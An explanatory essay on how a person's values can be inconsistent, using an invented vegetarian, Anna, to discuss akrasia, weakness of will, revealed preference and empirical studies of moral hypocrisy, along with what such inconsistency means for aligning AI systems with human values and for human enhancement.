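# Inconsistency within a person's values and what it means for aligning AI and enhancing people

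## What it means for a person's values to be inconsistent

People often act against their own values, and a person can hold two values that she cannot live up to at the same time. Moral philosophers have argued about both problems for centuries, and psychologists have tried to measure them. They also matter to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, because an AI system built to act on a person's values needs some way of dealing with a person who does not live by those values. In the debate over human enhancement, some philosophers ask whether medicine or technology should bring people's conduct closer to what they value.

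Anna, an invented person, thinks eating meat is wrong, and she neither buys nor cooks it. But every other Sunday she has lunch with her family and eats the roast they have eaten for as long as she can remember. She values those lunches and the traditions that go with them.

What Anna *does*, what she *wants*, what she *wants to want*, what she *says* she values and what she *would value on reflection* can all differ. She eats the roast. She likes the taste, and she also wants to avoid a scene at lunch. But she wishes that the smell of the meat did not appeal to her. Philosophers call this a second-order desire, meaning a desire about which desires to have or act on. What she says she values depends on who is listening. She tells her colleagues that she is a vegetarian and tells her grandmother nothing. Her idealised values are those she would hold if she were better informed, thought about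 it for longer and made her views more coherent. Nobody can simply infer these from the other four. A visit to a slaughterhouse might make her stricter. A frank talk with her grandmother might persuade her that the roast was never important to the lunches, or that it matters more than she had supposed.

A waiter who saw Anna only when she was eating with her family would have good evidence that she is a contented meat eater, while a colleague who only heard her talk at work would have good evidence that she is a strict vegetarian.

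### Values, desires, preferences and judgements

A *value* is something that a person judges worth pursuing, protecting or honouring, not something she merely wants. Computer scientists often use a broader definition. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2026) follows an older psychological account in which values drive individual and shared decisions. Anna's appetite helps to drive her decision on Sunday, but she does not think that satisfying it is worth an animal's life, so it is one of her values only on the broader definition.

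A *desire* is a state of wanting something, and it inclines a person to get that thing whether or not she thinks it is worth having. A *preference* is a ranking of one thing above another. Anna can prefer the roast to the potatoes without valuing either.

A *judgement* is a view about what is good, right or best. Judgements can be mistaken in a way that a craving for lamb cannot. Some are more general than others. Anna's judgement that eating meat is wrong is about a type of act. She may or may not also judge that, all things considered, declining meat this Sunday is the best thing for her to do.

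### Three kinds of inconsistency

Suppose Anna eats a dish she knows is lamb while still believing that eating meat is wrong. This is a *value–conduct gap*, a difference between what a person values and what she does. Her act is also *akrasia* if she eats the lamb freely and intentionally while judging that it would be best to decline. Akrasia is the philosophers' term for acting against one's own judgement in this way. But Anna may have decided that accepting the dish is best on this one day because her grandmother is unwell. Her conduct then still departs from one of her values, and she may feel bad about it, but it is not akrasia because she has done what she judged best.

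In a *value conflict*, a person holds two values and cannot satisfy both. Anna values both the lives of animals and her family's traditions. An essay on Big Think describes a simpler case, in which a friend invites a vegetarian to dinner, forgets that she doesn't eat meat, and serves her a pork chop. Even a strong-willed guest could face this difficulty, because she objects to eating the chop but does not want to embarrass her host. Until the plate arrived, she could easily respect both concerns.

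Two values can conflict in this way without contradicting each other as statements. A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together, as "animals' lives are worth protecting" and "my family's traditions are worth keeping" could be. The conflict comes from the circumstances. "Anna eats no meat" and "Anna takes a full part in the family meal" can both be true in a family that eats lentils on Sundays. But they cannot both be true if a full part in the meal includes eating the roast. If the family changes the menu, or is persuaded that a guest can take a full part without eating everything served, the conflict disappears without any change in Anna's values.

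Anna's beliefs would contradict each other if she thought both that eating meat is always wrong and that eating meat at family meals is permissible. These beliefs could not both be true in any circumstances, so she would have to give one up, whatever her family served. Someone who mistakes a conflict that depends on circumstances for a contradiction is likely to tell Anna that she must stop valuing something, when she could have asked her mother for a different lunch.

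The remaining kind of inconsistency is between *choices*. A person may choose one way on Monday and the opposite way on Sunday, or answer the same question differently when the wording changes. For example, Anna says no when asked whether she would eat an animal because it tastes good. She also says no when asked whether she would refuse a dish her grandmother has cooked for her, even though at the family table both questions are about the same meat dish.

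A person's preferences can also be inconsistent as a set, even when there is a sensible reason for each one. Suppose Anna has three options for Sunday: eat the roast with everyone else (A), bring her own dish (B), or stay at home (C). She prefers A to B, because bringing a dish would slight the cook. She prefers B to C, because at least she would be there. And she prefers C to A, because staying away is better than eating an animal. These preferences form a *preference cycle*, which leaves her with no best option, because whichever she picks, she likes another better. A preference cycle doesn't have to involve moral values, and a person could have one about wallpaper.

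A person's choices can differ without being inconsistent. Someone who orders soup in January and salad in July is consistent if she wants a meal that suits the weather. Whether two choices conflict depends on how an observer describes the options, and leaving out something that matters to the chooser can make consistent choices look inconsistent.

### Slips, changes of mind and hypocrisy

Anna, who values not eating meat, might eat a bowl of soup without knowing that her father made it with beef stock. Her action conflicts with her values only by accident, and telling her what is in the soup is enough to correct the mistake. Such a mistake is not evidence of how firmly she holds the value or how it ranks against her others.

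A change of mind is different again. If Anna has thought the matter over and now believes that eating meat is acceptable, her lunch conflicts only with values she used to have. According to an article from the Prindle Institute, which publishes on ethics, it seems unfair to call people hypocrites for acting against views they have given up, though outsiders can find it hard to tell a change of mind from hypocrisy. One clue is whether the new view lasts. If Anna came to approve of meat at noon every other Sunday and disapproved of it again by evening, few people would say she had changed her mind, and her choices would be inconsistent over time.

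Hypocrisy overlaps with these kinds of inconsistency but doesn't match any of them exactly. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* treats it as a clash between a person's normative claims (claims about what people ought to do) and her behaviour. On that account, if Anna tells her brother that he ought not to eat lamb, she commits herself to a universal claim that also covers her. Ordinary usage is less uniform. In *Hypocrisy*, Alicke, Gordon and Rose asked research participants whether the people in a range of scenarios had behaved hypocritically. The scenarios varied in such things as intent to deceive, weakness of will and whether the person had stated the attitude in public. The participants' judgments often differed from what philosophers had supposed. The word "hypocrite" is therefore poorly suited to classifying cases like Anna's, because it carries blame and people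 apply it on several grounds at once.

It is also unclear whether Anna holds the value in the first place. She says that eating meat is wrong, but twice a month she behaves like someone who thinks otherwise. Tumulty discusses the parallel problem for beliefs in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*. According to Tumulty, a person who does not quite believe one thing need not believe some other thing instead, because she can fail at one cognitive activity without succeeding at a different one. In some cases there is no definite fact about whether she has the belief. Similarly, "Anna values animals' lives" might be neither plainly true nor plainly false. Tumulty is also attracted to the view that ascribing an attitude to someone can help to shape it. On this view, Anna may become more of a vegetarian if everyone at work treats her as one.

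### Value alignment, for machines and for people

*Value alignment* means that something accords with a given set of values, so calling something aligned is incomplete unless we specify whose values we mean.

The phrase belongs mainly to AI research. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes the challenge as ensuring that AI systems accord with human values and remain under human control. It quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who warned in 2019 that people may unintentionally give machines objectives that do not quite match their own. The basic set-up is older than AI. *Positive AI* (2023) notes that economists and lawyers had already studied it as the principal–agent problem, in which one party, the agent, has to pursue the interests of another, the principal. For example, a manager may pursue a larger office instead of the larger profit the owner wants.

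Researchers use the term "value alignment" loosely. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers on the subject, from a search that ran up to November 2023, and found broad agreement on the idea but definitions that were varied, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some researchers treat alignment as coordinating objective functions, the numerical scores that a system tries to maximise. Others mean a fit between values and social norms. McKinlay and colleagues define it as a continuing process between humans and autonomous agents that has to cope with the cognitive limits of both and balance the conflicting demands that arise from different groups' values. This definition covers conflict between groups but does not explicitly mention conflict within one person.

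*Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between humans and AI, reports that researchers often treat "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" as interchangeable when they describe what AI should be aligned with. This might do little harm if people were perfectly consistent, but suppose that Anna tells an AI shopping assistant to order the usual things for Sunday lunch at her parents' house. Her instruction covers a leg of lamb, her intention is a pleasant afternoon, her preference depends on when the assistant asks her, and her values count both for and against the order. *Position* chooses values as the goal, and takes this to mean that AI systems do what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it. But Anna's values conflict, so it is unclear how she herself would define what she ought to do.

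We can ask whether a person's own conduct accords with her values, just as we ask whether an AI's does. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar raised this question in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023). In the usual picture of alignment, researchers try to bring a system A into some relation f with a system H, the human. Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether f is *reflexive*, meaning that everything stands in that relation to itself. For example, "is the same age as" is reflexive, but "is a sibling of" is not. They conclude that, under most existing proposals about what alignment means, it is either unclear whether a human being is aligned with herself or clear that she is not. They picture a person as a set of parts with different goals, together with some procedure that turns those goals into action.

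In the same year, the philosophers Ariela Tubert, of the University of Puget Sound, and Justin Tiehen published *Value alignment, human enhancement, and moral revolutions*. They observe that people's values do not always agree with their behaviour or with one another, and call this self-misalignment. While Kulveit and Hadshar are concerned with what an AI should do about such people, Tubert and Tiehen see room for projects that would change the people to bring them into closer alignment with themselves.

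A preference cycle can arise among mere wants, so it need not involve self-misalignment in this sense. It is still a problem for anyone trying to learn a person's values from her choices, because if Anna's choices form a cycle, no ranking of her options will fit all of them. Developers of language models do something close to learning values from choices when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that relies on data about people's preferences.

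*Moral enhancement* is an intervention meant to improve a person's moral motives, judgement or conduct. In *The Art of Misunderstanding Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue for moral enhancement by traditional means and, if these prove possible, biomedical ones. *Cognitive enhancement* is an intervention meant to improve memory, attention, reasoning or other mental capacities. It need not involve a drug, and in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* Nyholm considers whether AI could be a form of it.

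### What someone who deals with Anna has to decide

Someone who acts on Anna's behalf, such as a friend managing her affairs while she is ill or an engineer designing her shopping assistant, needs to know what kind of inconsistency her values have. Urging her to be firmer with herself won't help if she cares about two things and can have only one. They also need to check that the inconsistency is real, because Anna may have changed her mind or given her colleagues a flattering account of what she eats.

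If the inconsistency is real, they have to decide which side has authority. Perhaps the resolutions Anna makes on Monday express her values, and she is only giving in when she breaks them on Sunday. Or perhaps the resolutions reflect opinions she borrowed from her colleagues, and what she does on Sunday shows what she cares about. The engineer then has to decide what the assistant should follow. This is a version of what Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call the normative part of the alignment problem. They doubt that human preferences are a safe answer, given humanity's moral record.

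The next question is whether anyone should try to change Anna, with her consent, so that her values and what she does on Sundays agree. Consistency cannot be the only aim, because she would be just as consistent if she stopped caring about animals.

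## Acting against one's own judgement

Suppose Anna has thought about this Sunday in advance. Her grandmother is well, her family could cope with a refusal, and Anna has concluded that, all things considered, it would be best to decline the roast. On Saturday night she resolves to pass the dish along without taking any. At lunch she eats two slices of lamb. If someone asked her while she was eating, she would still say that it would be better not to.

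If all of this is true, Anna's lunch is a case of akrasia, but philosophers since Socrates have doubted whether all of it could be true at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains the doubt by comparing three choices. Julie picks the more expensive of two options, and Jimmy picks a chocolate mousse over a healthier bowl of cereal. Neither choice is puzzling, because price and health are only two of the things that matter to them. Joseph, however, does one thing while convinced that another would be better all things considered. His judgement already takes account of price, health, pleasure and everything else, so it is hard to see what else could move him to act against it. Observers start to suspect that he isn't free or isn't really convinced.

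### Socrates and Aristotle

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates concludes that nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is bad. He rejects the popular opinion that someone can know what is best and still fail to do it because pleasure overcomes him.

Plato's Socrates first gets his listeners to agree that pleasure is the only thing people call good for its own sake, and pain the only thing they call bad. When people call a pleasure bad, they mean that it leads to later pain, such as disease or poverty. "Good" and "pleasant" are therefore two names for one thing, so Socrates swaps them. "He did what he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him" becomes "he did what he knew was bad because good overcame him", which Socrates thinks is ridiculous. The good must have been smaller than the bad that came with it, or there would have been no mistake. So the person accepted a larger amount of pain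 for a smaller amount of pleasure, and Socrates thinks only someone who had measured them wrongly would do this. Pleasures seem greater when they are near, just as objects look bigger when they are close. Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and that the cure is an "art of measuring".

On this account, Anna overrates the lamb because it is in front of her and gives too little weight to how she will feel on Monday. But the argument depends on its first step, which treats "wrong" and "unpleasant" as interchangeable. Anna's objection to eating lamb isn't that it will reduce her pleasure later. If the two words mean different things to her, Socrates cannot swap them, and it isn't ridiculous to say that she did what she knew was wrong because it was pleasant.

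Aristotle tried to keep what was right in this view while admitting that people do lose control of themselves. Book 7 of his *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes between having knowledge and using it. A sleeping geometer, for example, has knowledge of geometry but isn't using it. Acting against one's knowledge would be strange only if one were using it at that moment.

Aristotle adds that acting on a general belief also requires a particular one. To act on "I should not eat animals", Anna needs to have in mind that the food on her fork is an animal. She may also believe that roast lamb is delicious and that this is roast lamb. If she is hungry, her appetite leads her to act on the second pair of beliefs, and she eats without using her knowledge that this is an animal. Aristotle compares people in this state to those who are asleep, mad or drunk. He points out that a drunk can recite the verses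 of Empedocles, and that students who have only begun to learn a subject can string together its phrases. Anna's remark between mouthfuls would therefore not convince him that she was using what she knew.

Scholars disagree about how much ignorance Aristotle attributed to people who act against their own judgement. Richard Kraut sets out two readings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*. On the first, emotion is the stronger force, and Aristotle is only refusing to call anyone a practical knower who fails to act on what she knows. On the second, she temporarily loses a clear view of what she should do. Kraut finds the first reading hard to defend because Aristotle says that the person's ignorance later dissolves and she becomes a knower again, which could not happen if her ignorance were only her failure to act.

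We can test Aristotle's explanation by supposing that Anna's brother says to her, "You know that's lamb." If she puts down her fork, she had the knowledge but wasn't using it until he reminded her. If she says "I know" and keeps eating, Aristotle's explanation looks much weaker.

### Davidson's three claims

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, gave the problem its modern form in 1970. Holton (2009), in *Akrasia*, a handout for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents it as three claims, which come to this:

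1. If a person wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do x if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If a person judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than she wants to do y.
3. People sometimes intentionally do y while judging that x would be better and believing that they are free to do either.

Let x be declining the lamb and y be eating it. Anna judges that declining would be better, so by claim 2 she wants to decline more than she wants to eat. She believes she is free to do either, so by claim 1, if she does either intentionally, she declines. But by claim 3, she may eat the lamb intentionally while making the same judgement. At least one claim must be false or mean something slightly different from what it seems to mean.

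Claim 1 means little more than that what people do on purpose depends on what they most want. Everyday experience supports claim 3, and Davidson was "absolutely certain" that such actions exist, though he thought nobody could prove it. The case for claim 2 is that judgements about what is best seem to have a special connection with action. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that without this connection, thinking about what would be best to do would be like thinking about what would be chic to do, and would matter only to the decisions of people who happened to care about it.

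Davidson's solution was to separate two kinds of judgement. A *conditional* judgement ranks options in light of particular considerations. Anna can judge that declining is better in light of the animal's life and that eating is better in light of the taste, without contradicting herself. If she then judges that declining is better in light of everything relevant, that judgement is still conditional. An *unconditional* judgement is simply that declining is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the detective Hercule Poirot, who may see that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it.

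Davidson takes claim 2 to be about unconditional judgements and claim 3 to be about conditional ones, so all three claims can be true. As Holton explains, the akratic person draws her unconditional judgement from only some of the considerations. Anna judges that declining is better given all the considerations, but then concludes from the taste alone that eating is better, and acts on that conclusion. Her two judgements are consistent, but she has broken what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to act on all the relevant reasons available to them. She has a reason to eat the lamb but, in her own view, no reason to eat it rather than decline.

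The main objection is that people also seem to act against their unconditional judgements. Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next day. A friend assumes that Sam must think it best to drink, but Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain and is drinking anyway. Sam has no conclusion left to draw, so he is not in Poirot's position. Neither is Anna, if she decided on Saturday that declining was simply the better thing to do. Davidson would have to say that both are wrong about their own judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later philosophers think that he did not show how weakness of will is possible.

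*Acting against your better judgement* (2020) tries to repair his account. It proposes that a person's better judgement is unconditional after all, but is about what is desirable from the rational perspective she thinks she ought to have. Anna could then sincerely judge the matter from that perspective and still be drawn to the lamb from another.

Others weaken claim 2. Alfred Mele argues that how strongly a person wants something can fail to match how highly she rates it, for example because the reward is close. Michael Stocker adds that mood and energy also affect how far a judgement moves someone. If judgements about what is best usually, but not always, move people, then cases like Sam's and Anna's are possible, and such judgements still matter more to action than judgements about what is chic. This seems easier to accept than denying what Sam says about himself. But the further a want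 is from the person's own assessment, the more she looks like someone moved by a force she can't control, and then it becomes doubtful whether she acted freely.

### Akrasia and weakness of will

Davidson and his critics used "weakness of will" as another name for akrasia, but in 1999 Richard Holton argued that the two are different. In a passage quoted in *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007), he held that the central cases of weakness of will are those in which people fail to act on their intentions. He had in mind *resolutions*, which are intentions that people form to hold out against inclinations they expect to feel later. His later definition, given in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, is that a weak-willed person unreasonably revises a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat.

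Holton and May (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, describe a smoker who admits it would be best to stop but has never resolved to. She is akratic every time she lights a cigarette, but she is not weak-willed on Holton's definition, because she has no resolution to break.

In the opposite case, a man expects to feel lazy on Tuesday, so he resolves on Monday to run five miles that day. On Tuesday he does feel lazy, and he persuades himself that a rest would be better for him. When he rests, he is doing what he judges best at the time, so he is not akratic, but he has given up his resolution because of the laziness it was meant to overcome.

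Anna is both akratic and weak-willed, because she broke Saturday's resolution while still thinking it best to decline. If the smell of the lamb had led her to believe that one lunch makes no difference, she would have been weak-willed without being akratic. The philosopher Alison McIntyre argues that a person who gives in but stays clear-headed about her reasons has usually done better than one who persuades herself that giving in is all right.

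Not every broken resolution is a failure. Someone who breaks a leg on Tuesday morning has good reason not to run. Aristotle's example is Neoptolemus, a character in a play by Sophocles, who agrees to tell a lie and then abandons the plan because he loves the truth. A person can also keep a resolution and still be akratic, acting against their best judgement. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* discusses people who show strength of will in doing this. Anna would be one of them if she judged it best to accept the lamb for an ailing grandmother's sake, but refused it by force of will.

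Holton originally claimed that his definition captured what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". Holton and May withdrew that claim after running experiments on how people use the phrase. People were readier to call someone weak-willed if she acted against her judgement or broke a resolution, but neither was enough by itself, and it also mattered whether the action was morally good or bad. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) accepts that there are two failures but argues that akrasia is the more basic one, and that a broken resolution is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. This fits Anna, who made her resolution on Saturday because she expected to act against her judgement on Sunday. The distinction also affects what would help, since the smoker has made no resolution that she could be reminded of.

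### Whether conduct shows what a person values

All these accounts give at least some weight to the value Anna professes. A rival view holds that she values what she chooses, whatever she says. Economists infer how a person ranks her options from her choices, and call this ranking her *revealed preference*. Treated as a theory of what someone values, revealed preference implies that there is no gap between Anna's values and her conduct. On this view, she values a roast lunch with her family more than the life of a lamb, and she has shown this every other Sunday for years.

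The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar view in 1952. He started from the idea that value judgements serve to guide conduct. If so, "I ought to decline" has to answer the question "What shall I do?", and Hare thought that only a command to oneself, such as "Let me decline", could answer it. He also held that nobody can sincerely accept such a command and not carry it out when the time has come and they are able to. So if Anna can decline and doesn't, she does not really judge that she ought to.

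Hare allowed two explanations of cases that look like akrasia. The person may be psychologically unable to do otherwise, as he thought Medea was in the Greek myth. Or the person may be using "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to report what other people would say. When Anna tells her colleagues that one ought not to eat meat, she may mean only that people like them think so.

Some people do fit each description. But the philosopher J. L. Austin described a diner at a college table who is tempted to take two portions of ice cream when there is one for each person. He takes both, without snatching them or wolfing them down. People often give in to temptation calmly, Austin observed, "and even with finesse". The diner is not helpless, and nothing in the story suggests that he is merely repeating other people's opinions about sharing. The weak point in Hare's argument is its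 last step, because a person can sincerely accept an instruction and still fail to carry it out.

Regret is some evidence against the view that conduct alone shows what a person values. Aristotle used it to tell the akratic person, who regrets his choice, from the self-indulgent person, who doesn't because he thinks he should pursue whatever pleasure is at hand. If Anna ranked the roast first, she got what she wanted on Sunday and had no unpleasant surprises, so it is hard to see what she would regret. However, expressing regret takes little effort, so a defender of revealed preference can dismiss it as more talk.

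*Precommitment*, in which a person restricts her own later choices, is harder to dismiss. Suppose Anna's family is eating at a restaurant this Sunday. She can order the vegetarian dish on the day at no extra cost, or pay £10 to fix that order on Friday, with no changes allowed at the table. Paying only removes her option to choose something else, which would make no sense if she had a single ranking of the dishes that stayed the same from Friday to Sunday. If she ranked the lamb first, she would be paying to miss it, and if she ranked the vegetarian dish first, she could order it on Sunday without the fee.

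A defender of revealed preference can reply that Anna has one ranking on Friday and another on Sunday. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that this might happen because people discount delayed rewards along a hyperbola, so that a reward gains value very steeply as it gets close. In a simple version, the present value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Suppose the pleasure of eating the lamb on Sunday has a size of 6, and the satisfaction Anna will feel on Monday if she has refused it has a size of 10. On Friday the lamb is worth 6/3 = 2 to her and the refusal is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so she prefers to refuse. By Sunday lunch the lamb is worth 6/1 = 6 and the refusal 10/2 = 5, so she prefers to eat. If each day of delay instead took off a fixed proportion of the value, whichever reward was ahead on Friday would still be ahead on Sunday. The hyperbola makes Socrates'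 comparison with near and distant objects more exact, but Anna need not be ignorant of anything. She can foresee the switch, which is why she might pay the £10.

This reply explains the payment, but it abandons the claim that Anna's conduct shows a single thing that she values. She chose both the payment and the lamb, and those choices alone don't settle whether Friday's ranking or Sunday's counts as hers. That needs a separate argument. Revealed preference works better as advice about evidence, which is to trust what a person gives something up to do over what she merely says. If Anna had eaten the roast for ten years without regret, and had never tried to avoid it or to arrange a different lunch, her conduct would be strong evidence against her professed value. Experiments can measure how often people's words and conduct differ, but they too leave open which of the two expresses what a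 person values.

### Signs that distinguish akrasia from its look-alikes

Anna might have eaten the lamb for several reasons other than akrasia. The table gives the most useful sign of each.

| What happened | What Anna thinks as she eats | What an observer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | It would be better to decline, and I could | She regrets it afterwards, and takes trouble to avoid a repeat |
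| Changed mind | Eating this is fine | The new view lasts, and she starts cooking meat at home |
| Compulsion | I can't stop | Even a strong new reason to decline makes no difference |
| Ignorance | This is the nut roast | She stops when someone tells her what it is |
| Insincerity | Eating this is fine, whatever I tell people | Her objections appear only when they impress someone |

A change of mind is easy to confuse with the rationalising that McIntyre describes, since in both cases Anna judges at lunch that eating is fine. An observer may have to wait to see whether her new view lasts.

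Compulsion is harder to rule out, because nobody can observe directly whether Anna was able to decline. One test is whether other reasons would have moved her. If she would have refused the lamb in front of a vegetarian colleague, she was able to refuse it. Another clue comes from the philosopher Gary Watson, whose idea August Gorman has developed in work on addiction and Tourette syndrome. People usually act on a desire to satisfy it, but someone acting compulsively acts only to be rid of it. Anna enjoys her lamb, which suggests an ordinary temptation. This clue does not settle every case, and addiction remains disputed. Nick Heather considers it a special kind of akrasia, in which people act against both their present judgement and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden disagrees, partly because many addicts put enough effort into abstaining to succeed at most other tasks, and some keep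 taking a drug they no longer enjoy.

Anna tells her colleagues one thing and her grandmother nothing, which suggests she is insincere. But she doesn't buy or cook meat even when she is alone and has nobody to impress. A defender of revealed preference could still say that she consistently prefers vegetables at home and lamb at her parents' house. That explanation fits what she eats but not Saturday's resolution, and it would fit even less well if she paid the restaurant £10 to keep the lamb off her plate.

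## How far people's conduct departs from what they profess

To measure the gap between values and conduct, researchers have to find out what people think is right and what they do, preferably for the same people. Both are hard to observe, because people tend to give answers that make them look good and few would welcome a researcher watching their daily lives. Researchers have instead staged choices in laboratories, checked survey answers against outside records, and tried to change what people intend to see whether their conduct changes too.

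### Fairness when nobody is watching

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) reports three studies of 80 women students. Each student had to assign one task to herself and another to a second participant. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. In the first study the experimenters did not mention morality, and 16 of the 20 students gave themselves the better task, although few of them thought afterwards that this had been the moral thing to do.

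When students could also flip a coin to decide, about half of them did so, and nine of these ten students then gave themselves the better task. The chance of winning at least nine of ten fair coin flips is only about 1%. About five of the ten should have won, so perhaps four lost and took the better task anyway. We can't tell which four, because a student who ignored the coin gives the same report as one who won. The experiment is therefore good evidence that conduct in the group departed from what students professed, but it doesn't show this for any particular student.

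Batson called this *moral hypocrisy*, meaning a public display of morality combined with private selfishness. Students who flipped the coin even rated their conduct as more moral than students who took the better task without flipping rated theirs.

In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and four co-authors tested whether the students were fooling themselves about the coin, for example by deciding after the flip which side meant what. Labelling the coin clearly prevented this, but the results were still unfair. They became fair when the experimenters made students self-aware, which led them to compare their conduct with their standards. But if students had not had those standards in mind before they acted, self-awareness led them to adjust the standards to fit their conduct, and they behaved less morally. A researcher who asks people about a norm only after they have broken it may therefore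 find no gap between the norm and their conduct, because they have already lowered the norm.

In a 2002 paper also called *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen tested another explanation for the flattering self-ratings. Students who won the flip honestly had nothing to feel bad about, so their ratings might have raised the average for everyone who used the coin. The results did not support this explanation.

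Critics have questioned whether the students did anything wrong. *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants* argues that two kinds of moral norm apply in these experiments, and that Batson mistook the effect of one of them for selfishness. Only one person can have the better task. A student may think she should give the other participant an equal chance, but also that people are entitled to look after their own interests when nobody else has a stronger claim. If so, taking the better task outright could be permissible, and giving it away would be generous. This is a reasonable defence of the 16 students in the first study. It works less well for a student who flips the coin, loses and takes the better task anyway, because she had already accepted the coin as the way to decide.

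The groups were also small, and a related result has not held up. In 2007 Valdesolo and DeSteno reported that people were more forgiving of a selfish act when a member of their own group committed it. Robertson and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 with 610 and 606 participants, in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. That failure doesn't count directly against the coin experiments, which measured people's own conduct, not how they judge others, but it is a reason to be cautious about exact percentages from groups of ten or twenty students.

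### Whether thinking about ethics narrows the gap

If people fall short because they haven't thought carefully about their values, those who think about ethics for a living should do better. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. These 573 replied out of 980 professors contacted in five American states. Each rated a list of actions from "very morally bad" to "very morally good" and then answered questions about their own conduct. The online survey had no back button, so respondents couldn't go back and soften a rating after admitting to the behaviour.

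Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, an earlier draft of the paper, give these figures for eating the meat of mammals:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating it as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Said they ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

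Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, and twice as likely to say they never ate it, but they were not reliably less likely to have eaten it the previous evening. The contrast was sharper among women philosophers born in 1960 or later. Of these, 81% rated eating meat as bad, but 38% had eaten it at their last evening meal, almost exactly the same proportion as among everyone else in the survey. These percentages are rough because the group included only 27 women.

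The professors' stated views did make some difference to what they ate. Among all those who rated eating meat as bad, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of those who rated it as neutral or good. None of the twelve people who gave it the worst possible rating had eaten it at that meal.

The 27% is not the share of people who broke their own rule. The professors rated *regularly* eating meat, and someone can think that somewhat bad without thinking it was wrong to eat meat last night. The survey could also miss people who do break their own rule. Anna, who eats her roast at lunch, could always truthfully say that her last evening meal contained no meat.

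People also make their conduct sound better than it is. Among professors who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before. If about half of all meat meals are evening meals, the figure should have been nearer 7%. To check some other answers directly, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Over 80% of each group had said it was bad not to respond consistently to such emails, but the professors who said so answered 63% of the emails they were sent, barely more than the 61% answered by the rest. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email, only 31% answered all three. Some later said they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised, which may account for part of the difference. But Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) also found at best a weak relation between the replies professors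 claimed to send and those they sent.

Nearly all the professors who said they had voted in the 2008 presidential election, and whose records the researchers could find, had done so. Because exaggeration varies by behavior, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every answer.

When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined their measures, they found that ethicists were no more consistent than the other two groups. In all three groups, the correlation between what people rated as good or bad and what they did was about 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

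Later surveys complicate this result for meat. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) describes Schönegger and Wagner's replication in German-speaking countries, which also found that ethicists behaved no better overall. These ethicists did, however, disapprove of eating meat more strongly and report eating less of it. When Hou and colleagues ran the survey in mainland China, most professors were neutral about eating meat, but the ethicists were again stricter, and their reported conduct matched their views. Only 368 of the 4,482 professors contacted in China replied, and ethicists were almost three times as likely to reply as the others, so the groups may not be comparable.

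These surveys can't show that studying ethics changes what anyone eats, because people who already avoid meat might be more likely to become ethicists. To find out whether changing people's minds changes their conduct, researchers have to change some people's minds and compare them with a group they left alone.

### How far conduct follows intention

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something or to a comparison group, and then compared what the two groups did. An intention is not the same as a value, since Anna can value animals' lives without having decided what to do this Sunday. But an intention is closer to action, so conduct should follow it more closely than it follows a general opinion about right and wrong.

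On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) and conduct by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group and did more than about 64% of them. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

Some of the change in conduct may not have come through intentions. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report that Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which the treatment hardly changed intentions, but conduct still shifted by 0.20. One possible reason is that the treatments made people more confident that they could carry out the behavior.

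More recent reviews also find that conduct shifts less than intention, though the gap varies. Conner and Norman describe an analysis of 11 experiments on physical activity, in which intention shifted by 0.45 and conduct by only 0.15. In another 25 experiments, on exercise and healthy eating, the shifts were 0.64 and 0.41. A third analysis covered 87 treatments that changed people's attitudes, meaning how favourably they viewed some behaviour. Attitudes shifted by 0.47 and conduct by 0.38. These treatments worked better when they encouraged people to do more of something than when they asked people to do less of it.

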